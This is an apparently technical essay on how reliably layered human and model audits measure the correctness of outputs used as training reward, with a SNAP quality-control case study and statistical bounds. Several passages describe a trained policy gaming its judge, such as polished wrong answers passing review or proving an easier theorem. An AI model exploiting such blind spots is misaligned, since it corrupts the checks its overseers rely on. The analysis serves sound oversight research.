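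### Re-reviews of American food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive. State reviewers then recheck a random sample of cases, and the federal agency in charge, the Food and Nutrition Service, re-reviews a random part of that sample. In fiscal year 2011, the states reviewed 51,959 cases and federal staff re-reviewed 20,022 of them.

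Federal regulations prescribe how to combine the two layers. With y for the state's finding on a case and z for the federal one, the formula in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* is

(average z over re-reviewed cases) + b × (average y over all reviewed cases − average y over re-reviewed cases).

If b is 1, this is the layered estimate without a cheap judge. The regulation estimates b by regressing the federal findings on the state ones, so b has the same function as the weight λ in the debiased reward. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that with a well-chosen weight, the result is no noisier than an estimate from the expensive labels alone.

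So the formula was sound, but a 2015 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, found problems with the federal re-reviews. Federal reviewers had disagreed with the state in just 129 of the 20,022 cases, or 0.6%. The inspectors drew a random sample of 60 re-reviews from eight states and judged that federal staff had not properly conducted 27 of them. In 10 of the 60, the federal reviewer had agreed with an incorrect state finding. One state had recorded a recipient's monthly income as $1,751, although its own file mentioned another $350 to $500 a month from an uncle.

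The federal reviewers had not done a full independent review of any of the 60 cases, because they accepted partial files that the states had selected. One supervisor said that regional managers expected staff to accept the state's finding unless something in the state's file proved it wrong. In the layered reward, this deference pulls z towards y and shrinks the correction. If the reviewer in the running example adopted the expert's label in half of the cases where they would have chosen a different label independently, the estimate would fall only to 62.9% instead of 60.8%. The interval would also narrow, because the two layers would seem to disagree less.

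The states had reasons to understate the errors they found, since a low error rate could earn them a bonus and a high one could bring a penalty. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, consultants taught state reviewers to keep looking for offsetting facts when they found an error, but not when they found none. One state sent 53 error cases to a committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%. In seven states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before a consultant arrived to the year after. The agency objected that other improvements might have contributed.

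In a third layer of review, the agency's national office checked samples of the federal re-reviews and found between 21% and 60% of them inadequate, depending on the region. The office treated the results as training material and did not require regions to submit formal plans to correct the problems.

After a wider examination, USDA could not validate the data of 42 of the 53 state agencies, so it could not calculate a national rate for 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It published none for 2016 either. After introducing new controls and retraining, USDA reported a rate of 6.3% for 2017 in *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018). The last rate before the break was 3.66%, according to FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported*, and the department attributed the rise to better measurement. It had no reliable figures for the years in between, so nobody can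 say exactly how much of the increase was real.

The scheme is still in use. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that from October 2027 a state's error rate will determine what share of its SNAP benefits it must pay, from zero to 15%. They put the average standard error of a state's rate at about 1.1 percentage points, which makes a 95% interval wider than the 2-point bands that set the payments. They also estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 for each case the states sample. The standard error is computed from the state and federal reviewers' findings, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both make, and the new rule gives states a stronger motive to produce such mistakes.

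### The top layer is still a judgement

The inspectors' verdicts were judgements too, and the agency disputed several as misreadings of its policy. Adding more layers of audits doesn't solve this, because the labels below the top layer cancel and the reward averages to the last reviewer's verdict, which could also be wrong.

More layers also add noise quickly. Suppose a perfect third reviewer checks 20 of the 100 re-audited outputs in the running example. This removes the last 0.8 points of bias but raises the typical error of the estimate from 4.1 points to 5.2, because the final correction is estimated from only 20 labels. If training used the same audit shares, each label that the third reviewer overturned would change a reward by 500.

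A developer can instead try to anchor the top layer in something other than an opinion.

**Executed tests** check whether a program gives the expected result on particular inputs, regardless of how persuasive the code looks. But someone has to choose the inputs and expected results, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that fail correct programs. Tests can also be too lenient to serve as the top label. If hidden tests in the running example pass every correct program but catch only 60% of the wrong ones, they pass 76% of all programs. Using them in place of the reviewer would then increase the bias from 0.8 points to 16. Tests are more useful alongside the reviewer. If a program fails whenever either the tests or the reviewer fail it, the pass rate is 59.6%, provided that the tests and the reviewer miss different errors.

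A proof checker is a program that accepts a **formal proof** only if every step follows from the stated rules, so it can establish that a theorem holds or that a program meets a written specification for all inputs. A person still has to check that the theorem is the one intended, because a policy can earn full reward by proving an easier one. The lack of a formal proof is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because a correct argument may be hard to formalise.

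**Delayed outcomes** don't depend on persuading a reviewer. Examples include whether a forecast comes true, a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, or engineers have to withdraw a software change. But luck makes these outcomes noisy, and they may arrive after the policy has changed so much that the old errors are rare. They are also missing for outputs that nobody used. If developers install only the changes that the expert accepted, outcomes can show that 12% of accepted changes are wrong, as in the running example, but they can't reveal correct changes that the expert rejected. This layer has zero probability of auditing those rejected changes, and no weighting can correct for that.

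### Seeded items

Tests, proofs and outcomes help determine t for an output. To measure the auditor's accuracy, the developer can mix seeded items, which are outputs with known verdicts, into the ordinary audits and count how many the expert gets right.

Suppose the developer seeds 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If the expert passes 95 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones, the measured specificity is 0.80, give or take 8 points. Rogan and Gladen's formula then converts the expert's 65% pass rate into an estimate that (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 60% of the answers are correct. In this case the developer has removed the bias without a better reviewer. The seeds earn no reward because the policy did not write them for that prompt.

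The correction is reliable only if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the policy's own. If they are so easy that the expert catches 95 of 100, the formula gives (0.65 − 0.05)/0.90 = 66.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected pass rate. If they are so hard that the expert catches only 65, it gives (0.65 − 0.35)/0.60 = 50%.

There are reasons to expect both kinds of mismatch. Someone who plants an error usually changes one step in an otherwise good answer, which can make the error easier to notice. A developer who collects wrong outputs from old audits gets the ones that somebody caught, while training keeps the errors that pass. The detector that worked on deliberately flawed programs failed on Wen and colleagues' model, which shows that planted flaws can be a poor substitute for learned ones, although the gap may be smaller for human experts.

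On the other hand, a careful designer can make seeds unusually hard. Participants noticed fewer than half of the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Early in training, an ordinary policy makes many errors that are far easier to notice. A fixed set of seeds may therefore be harder to catch than the policy's errors at the start of a run and easier to catch than them at the end, and the developer would see a steady specificity throughout.

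Fresh seeds from the current policy reduce the problem. The developer can take outputs that an expert approved but that later failed a hidden test, and give them to another expert. These errors have already fooled an expert, but they exclude any error that the tests cannot detect.

Seeds also change how the auditor behaves. If a policy is right 95% of the time, 500 audits contain about 25 wrong outputs, and adding the 200 seeds raises the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 18%. An expert who sees errors more often may stay more alert and become stricter. In that case, the measured specificity is valid for audits made while the seeding continues, but not for earlier ones. An expert who can recognise the seeds will also take more care over them than over other outputs.

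Because the developer knows the correct verdicts for the seeds, it can also tell the expert which ones they got wrong. An ordinary audit scheme cannot provide this feedback.

### When the reviewer shares the expert's blind spots

A reviewer can be more accurate than the expert on average but no better on the errors that matter. A more senior reviewer still shares the training and methods that lead experts to make the same errors. Using a stronger language model as the reviewer may not provide any more independence, as the correlated errors in Kohli's panel suggest.

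This problem is not visible in the numbers. Suppose the reviewer in the running example has the same sensitivity and specificity as before but errs only on outputs that the expert also gets wrong. The estimate still centres on 60.8%. Because the reviewer is less independent, the two now disagree on 7.8% of outputs instead of 13.3%, and the interval shrinks from ± 7.8 points to about ± 6.6, which makes the scheme look more precise.

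Training then favors the wrong answers that both the expert and the reviewer pass. In the earlier example, a quarter of the wrong answers are polished. If the reviewer passes 20% of the polished ones and none of the plain ones, specificity is still 0.95, but polish raises a wrong answer's average reward by 0.20 instead of 0.60. Under the same penalty as before (β = 0.5), polished answers grow from 25% to 33% of the wrong ones, compared with 53% under the expert alone. So a reviewer who partly shares the expert's weakness still slows the spread of polished wrong answers considerably.

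If the expert and the reviewer always pass an error, z − y is always zero for it, and the layered reward equals the debiased reward however large q is. The policy loses reward for the mistakes that the reviewer catches but keeps it for those that both miss. As the policy stops making the mistakes that the reviewer catches, the reviewer overturns fewer of the expert's labels. A developer who saw the overturn rate fall towards the 0.6% of the SNAP re-reviews could not tell from the labels whether the expert had become reliable or the policy had found errors that both miss. Running a random sample of the outputs that both approved, or giving them to someone who works by a different method, would at least test the second possibility.

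## How far can the remaining error be bounded?

A developer who cannot find the wrong labels may still be able to guarantee that there are few of them, depending on what the developer knows about the auditors.

### What verdicts alone can establish

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if a panel's errors may depend on each other in any way, then without further assumptions its verdicts give no information about the share of correct items. The paper studies panels of language models, but the algebra is the same for human auditors.

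The proof is short. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, and let u be any pattern of verdicts, such as "the first two auditors pass and the third fails". The pattern occurs with frequency p(u) overall, q₁(u) among correct outputs and q₀(u) among wrong ones, so

p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u).

The developer observes only p. If q₁ and q₀ both equal p, the right-hand side is p(u) for every θ. Any share of correct outputs from 0 to 1 therefore fits the verdicts perfectly.

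In that scenario, the auditors react to something unrelated to correctness, such as neat formatting, and they may agree with each other almost all the time. The Dawid–Skene method rules this out by assuming independent errors. The weaker assumption that correct outputs pass at least as often as wrong ones does not rule it out, because equal pass rates satisfy that condition. More verdicts do not help either. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that a method whose 95% intervals are valid in all these cases must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, however large the sample.

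### Bounds from minimum accuracy

The range shrinks once the developer can put a number on the auditors' accuracy. Suppose an expert's sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, and let w be the share of outputs that the expert passes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Both halves follow from simple counting. The expert passes at least a share a of the correct outputs, so w is at least aθ, which gives the upper limit. The expert also fails at least a share b of the wrong outputs, so the share of wrong outputs is at most (1 − w)/b, which gives the lower limit.

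In the running example, w is 0.65. If the developer knows that a = 0.90 and b = 0.75, the true share lies between 53% and 72%. At the lower end, the expert passes every correct output and a quarter of the wrong ones. At the upper end, the expert passes no wrong outputs and fails a tenth of the correct ones. Both cases fit the pass rate, so w, a and b alone are not enough to narrow the interval.

| What the developer knows about the expert | Possible share of correct outputs |
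|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.90, specificity at least 0.75 | 53–72% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.95, specificity at least 0.80 | 56–68% |
| Sensitivity 0.90 to 0.98, specificity 0.75 to 0.85 | 55–67% |
| Sensitivity exactly 0.95, specificity exactly 0.80 | 60% |

The third row uses the expert's true rates as minimums and still leaves a range of 12 points, because the expert could be better than the minimum on either kind of output. Adding upper limits, as in the fourth row, narrows the range about as much as raising the minimums does.

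The developer has to get a and b from another source, such as seeded items or a second layer of audits. If the expert passes 95 of 100 correct seeds and fails 80 of 100 wrong ones, the developer can be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 0.887 and specificity at least 0.708. The range is then 51% to 73%, before allowing for sampling error in w. With ten times as many seeds, it is 55% to 70%. Adding seeds can't make the range narrower than the third row's 56% to 68% unless the developer also uses upper limits.

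#### Several auditors

These bounds allow the auditors' errors to depend on each other in any way. With several auditors, the developer can compute a range for each one and keep the overlap. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried this on 1,000 texts that three language models had classified. According to expert-adjudicated labels, 65% of the texts were toxic. Using GPT-4's verdicts alone, they bounded the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow the range, even when they used the full pattern of the three models' verdicts.

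The models' error rates came from the same 1,000 texts. Replacing those rates with cautious lower limits widened the range to 46.8–74.4%. If the data had recorded only how many models flagged each text, and not which ones, the original range would have been 34.8–73.1%. A developer should therefore store each auditor's verdict under that auditor's name.

The full distribution of graded scores can bound the share of correct items more tightly than the average score alone. In a simulation with six possible scores, correct items averaged at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and wrong ones at most 0.3. The overall average put the share of correct items between 38% and 81%, and the full distribution narrowed that range to between 48% and 78%. The distribution helps because only a fifth of the items had the top score, which limits how high the average of a large group of correct items can be.

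### From a range to a single number

If the developer knows both error rates exactly, the range collapses to a point, which the Rogan–Gladen formula gives:

θ = (w + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This returns exactly 60% for the running example, as in the example with seeded items. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator by a factor of 1/J.

With estimated rates, the result has a confidence interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an approximate variance of

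[variance of w + (1 − θ)² × (variance of specificity) + θ² × (variance of sensitivity)]/J²,

where each variance is that of the estimate. With 500 audits, 100 correct seeds and 100 wrong ones, the interval in the running example is about 8 points either way. That is roughly as wide as the interval from 500 audits and 100 re-audits.

Recent studies compare this formula with prediction-powered correction, which subtracts the average error and is the basis of the debiased reward. The studies use human labels to correct a language-model judge. The same comparison applies to a layered audit, where the expert replaces the judge and the reviewer's labels replace the human labels.

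#### When the two samples match

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that when the labelled items are a random sample of the items under evaluation, prediction-powered correction has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, so that J is 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from prediction-powered correction with the judge weighted by λ. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which also approaches zero.

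They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat three other models. With labels on a tenth of the votes, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, ruling out almost no possible win rates. The weighted method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as intended.

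#### When they differ

Lee and colleagues consider labelled items from an older or specially built collection, and assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while the share of correct answers changes. In their simulation, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of the answers under evaluation are correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays centred on 50% whatever share of the labelled answers is correct. The prediction-powered estimate shifts with that share, because the judge's average error depends on it. By the formula, the estimate is 40% when 25% of the labelled answers are correct, and 60% when 75% are.

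*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this pattern for its own method, which converts continuous judge scores into expected labels. When the labelled set was 30% correct and the test set about 51%, the method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's bias averaged less than 1 point. When the two sets matched, the paper's method needed far fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen for the same precision.

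The Rogan–Gladen correction loses its advantage if the error rates change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma only 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

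Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Weighted prediction-powered correction with separate labels for each model gave the right winner but an estimated gap of about 15 points, which was too large.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates, but shared rates can still distort the comparison when the check finds no difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Correcting both models with shared rates still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

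A training run also produces a sequence of models. The table applies corrections measured on the original policy A to two later policies. The first is 95% correct, and the expert has the same error rates on it as on A. The second is policy B from the earlier example, whose more convincing mistakes lower the expert's specificity to 0.65.

| | Policy A | Improved policy | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
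| True share correct | 60% | 95% | 58% |
| Expert's pass rate | 65.0% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| Pass rate minus the old bias of 5 points | 60.0% | 86.3% | 64.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 60.0% | 95.0% | 66.4% |
| Range with a = 0.90 and b = 0.75 | 53–72% | 88–100% | 60–78% |

The old error rates work perfectly for the improved policy but badly for B. They increase B's apparent lead over A from 4.8 points to 6.4, because the formula divides the difference in pass rates by J. The bounds also fail for B, because its specificity of 0.65 is below the assumed minimum of 0.75. Even if they had held, ranges almost 20 points wide could not have shown which of two policies 2 points apart was better.

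### Does a bound on the average protect a trained policy?

An estimate of θ describes the current policy's outputs. Training uses the expert's labels to choose a different policy, so the important question is how much true reward that choice can lose.

#### Errors that are small on every output

Suppose that the expert's expected label is within ε of the true reward on every output the policy could write. Any policy's average label is then within ε of its average true reward. If training finds the policy with the highest average label, then

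true reward of the chosen policy
≥ its average label − ε
≥ average label of the truly best policy − ε
≥ true reward of the truly best policy − 2ε.

The chosen policy is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. The gap reaches 2ε when the expert underrates the best policy by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. For example, with ε = 0.05, a policy that deserves 0.60 and one that deserves 0.50 can both score 0.55. If training also penalises distance from the starting model, the same argument applies to reward minus penalty, because the expert's errors do not affect the penalty.

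Pass/fail labels can give a stronger guarantee. If the expert has less than a 50% chance of a mistake on every output, each correct output has an expected label above 0.5 and each wrong one has an expected label below 0.5. A policy that is free to choose the best-scoring answer to each prompt will then choose a correct one whenever it can produce one. This is why evenly spread errors do little harm to the final policy.

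But the guarantee holds only if every output meets the condition. In earlier examples, a polished wrong answer passed 65% of the time and an unorthodox but valid proof 60% of the time. On a prompt where these are the policy's best options, the highest-scoring policy always gives the wrong answer.

#### Errors that are small on average

Audits measure averages over the current policy's outputs. Let ε now be the average size of the expert's error over those outputs, and suppose a new policy makes no output more than L times as likely as before. The expert's average error over the new policy's outputs can then be as large as L × ε, because all the errors could fall on outputs whose probability rises by the full factor L.

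Here ε has to be the average absolute error, which is 0.11 in the running example, rather than the net bias of 0.05, because errors that cancel now may not cancel after the policy changes. Suppose false acceptances and false rejections each make up 3% of outputs, so the net bias is zero. If a new policy made the false acceptances ten times as likely and the false rejections rare, the bias would rise to about 30 percentage points.

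Training can limit L by penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives no output more than e^(1/β) times its starting probability, which is 7.4 times for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Suppose every answer the policy can write to a hard prompt is wrong, and the expert always passes one misleading kind of answer and always fails the rest. If the misleading kind starts at 1% of the answers, training raises its share to 7% with β = 0.5 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

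The worst-case error is often much higher than the typical error. Under the bound L × ε, the expert could mislabel up to 81% of the new policy's outputs in the running example at β = 0.5. In the example of polished answers, on a prompt with the original mix of answers, the expert would mislabel about 10% of outputs after training, slightly fewer than before, because correct answers gain probability too. The bound must also hold for the hard prompt.

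A developer who tracks how far the policy has moved can get a tighter bound than L × ε. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the new policy's outputs and measured in nats. This divergence limits how much the total probability of any set of outputs can grow. The table applies that limit to the outputs the expert misjudges, whose total probability starts at 11%, assuming that the expert always gives the same output the same verdict.

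| Distance from the audited policy | Largest possible share of mislabelled outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 11% |
| 0.02 nats | 18% |
| 0.1 nats | 27% |
| 0.5 nats | 51% |
| 1 nat | 71% |
| 2.2 nats | 100% |

The guarantee weakens quickly at first and gives no useful bound once the distance reaches ln(1/ε), which is 2.2 nats for an expert who makes mistakes on 11% of outputs. This limit rises only slowly as the expert becomes more accurate. With mistakes on 1% of outputs, it would be 4.6 nats.

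Measuring the expert separately on recognisable kinds of output is a compromise between bounding error on every output and bounding only the overall average. If specificity is at least 0.90 on plain answers and 0.30 on polished ones, those minimums still hold when the policy shifts from plain to polished answers. However, the bound for the polished group is weaker. If the expert passes 80% of polished answers and sensitivity is at least 0.90, the true share of correct answers among them could be anywhere from 33% to 89%. The policy could also find a particular kind of polished answer that fools the expert more often than the group's average.

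### A calibration that failed on hard problems

Calibration can fail even if the policy does not exploit the scorer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a 26-billion-parameter judge that reports the probability that an answer is correct. A judge is calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. They adjusted the judge's scores using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept the adjustment fixed during training.

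On the full set of 5,584 training problems, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained on only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge now gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance. They found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the judge, which accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run. They attribute the judge's overestimate to the adjustment, which they had fitted to problems of mixed difficulty.

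This looks like the effect Lee and colleagues describe. Of the answers used for the adjustment, 36% were correct. Where only 17% are correct, the same evidence justifies less confidence, so a score of 0.50 should fall to about 0.27, even if the judge reacts to correct and wrong answers exactly as before. On the full set, where the policy was probably right well over 36% of the time, the judge erred in the opposite direction. A change in difficulty could also have altered how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and the experiment does not measure the two effects separately.

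The evidence is limited to one small policy, one subject and one run per reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. But the result shows that a new selection of prompts can invalidate a calibration just as a new policy can.

### What to measure again during training

The debiased reward measures the pass rate w again at every step, because the audited outputs come from the current policy. The expert's sensitivity and specificity need separate checks, and checking specificity is more urgent because training tends to lower it.

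An outdated specificity is most misleading when training seems to have gone well. By the earlier bound, the share of wrong outputs is at most the expert's fail rate divided by the specificity, b. If the expert fails only 2% of a late policy's outputs and the developer still assumes b = 0.75, the bound is 2.7%. If b has actually fallen to 0.10, up to 20% of the outputs could be wrong. The fail rate is 2% in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the audits which value of b is correct.

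Measuring specificity again takes more work as the policy improves, because it requires wrong outputs, which become rarer. A reviewer needs to find about 170 wrong outputs to have an even chance of confirming that specificity is at least 0.75 when its true value is 0.80. That takes roughly 430 random re-audits when the policy is 60% correct and 3,500 when it is 95% correct. Using seeded items takes less work, but they may no longer resemble the policy's own mistakes.

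A developer can do without b by having the reviewer check a random sample of the outputs the expert has just passed. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if at least a share ρ of those outputs is correct, then θ is at least ρ × w. If a reviewer finds no mistakes in 300 of them, ρ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. With w = 0.98, at least 97% of the policy's outputs would be correct. This guarantee applies only to the policy and prompts that produced the sample, because ρ changes with the share of correct outputs even if the expert's error rates stay the same.

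The distance table can help a developer decide when to repeat the check. If mistakes start at 11% of outputs, a developer who wants to rule out a rate above 18% would have to measure again after every 0.02 nats of movement, and sooner if the mix of prompts changes. Repeated checks also need stricter confidence levels. With 20 checks at 95% confidence, the developer would expect one false guarantee, so they might use 99.75% for each check.

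Comparing two auditors can expose some outdated assumptions. Suppose one auditor reads programs and passes 85% of them, with assumed minimums of a = 0.90 and b = 0.75, while another runs tests and passes 60%, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90. The first auditor's verdicts imply that 80% to 94% of the programs are correct, and the second's imply 56% to 63%. These ranges don't overlap, so unless sampling error explains the gap, at least one of the assumed minimums is false. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer propose a general test of this kind, but it cannot detect a mistake that both auditors make.
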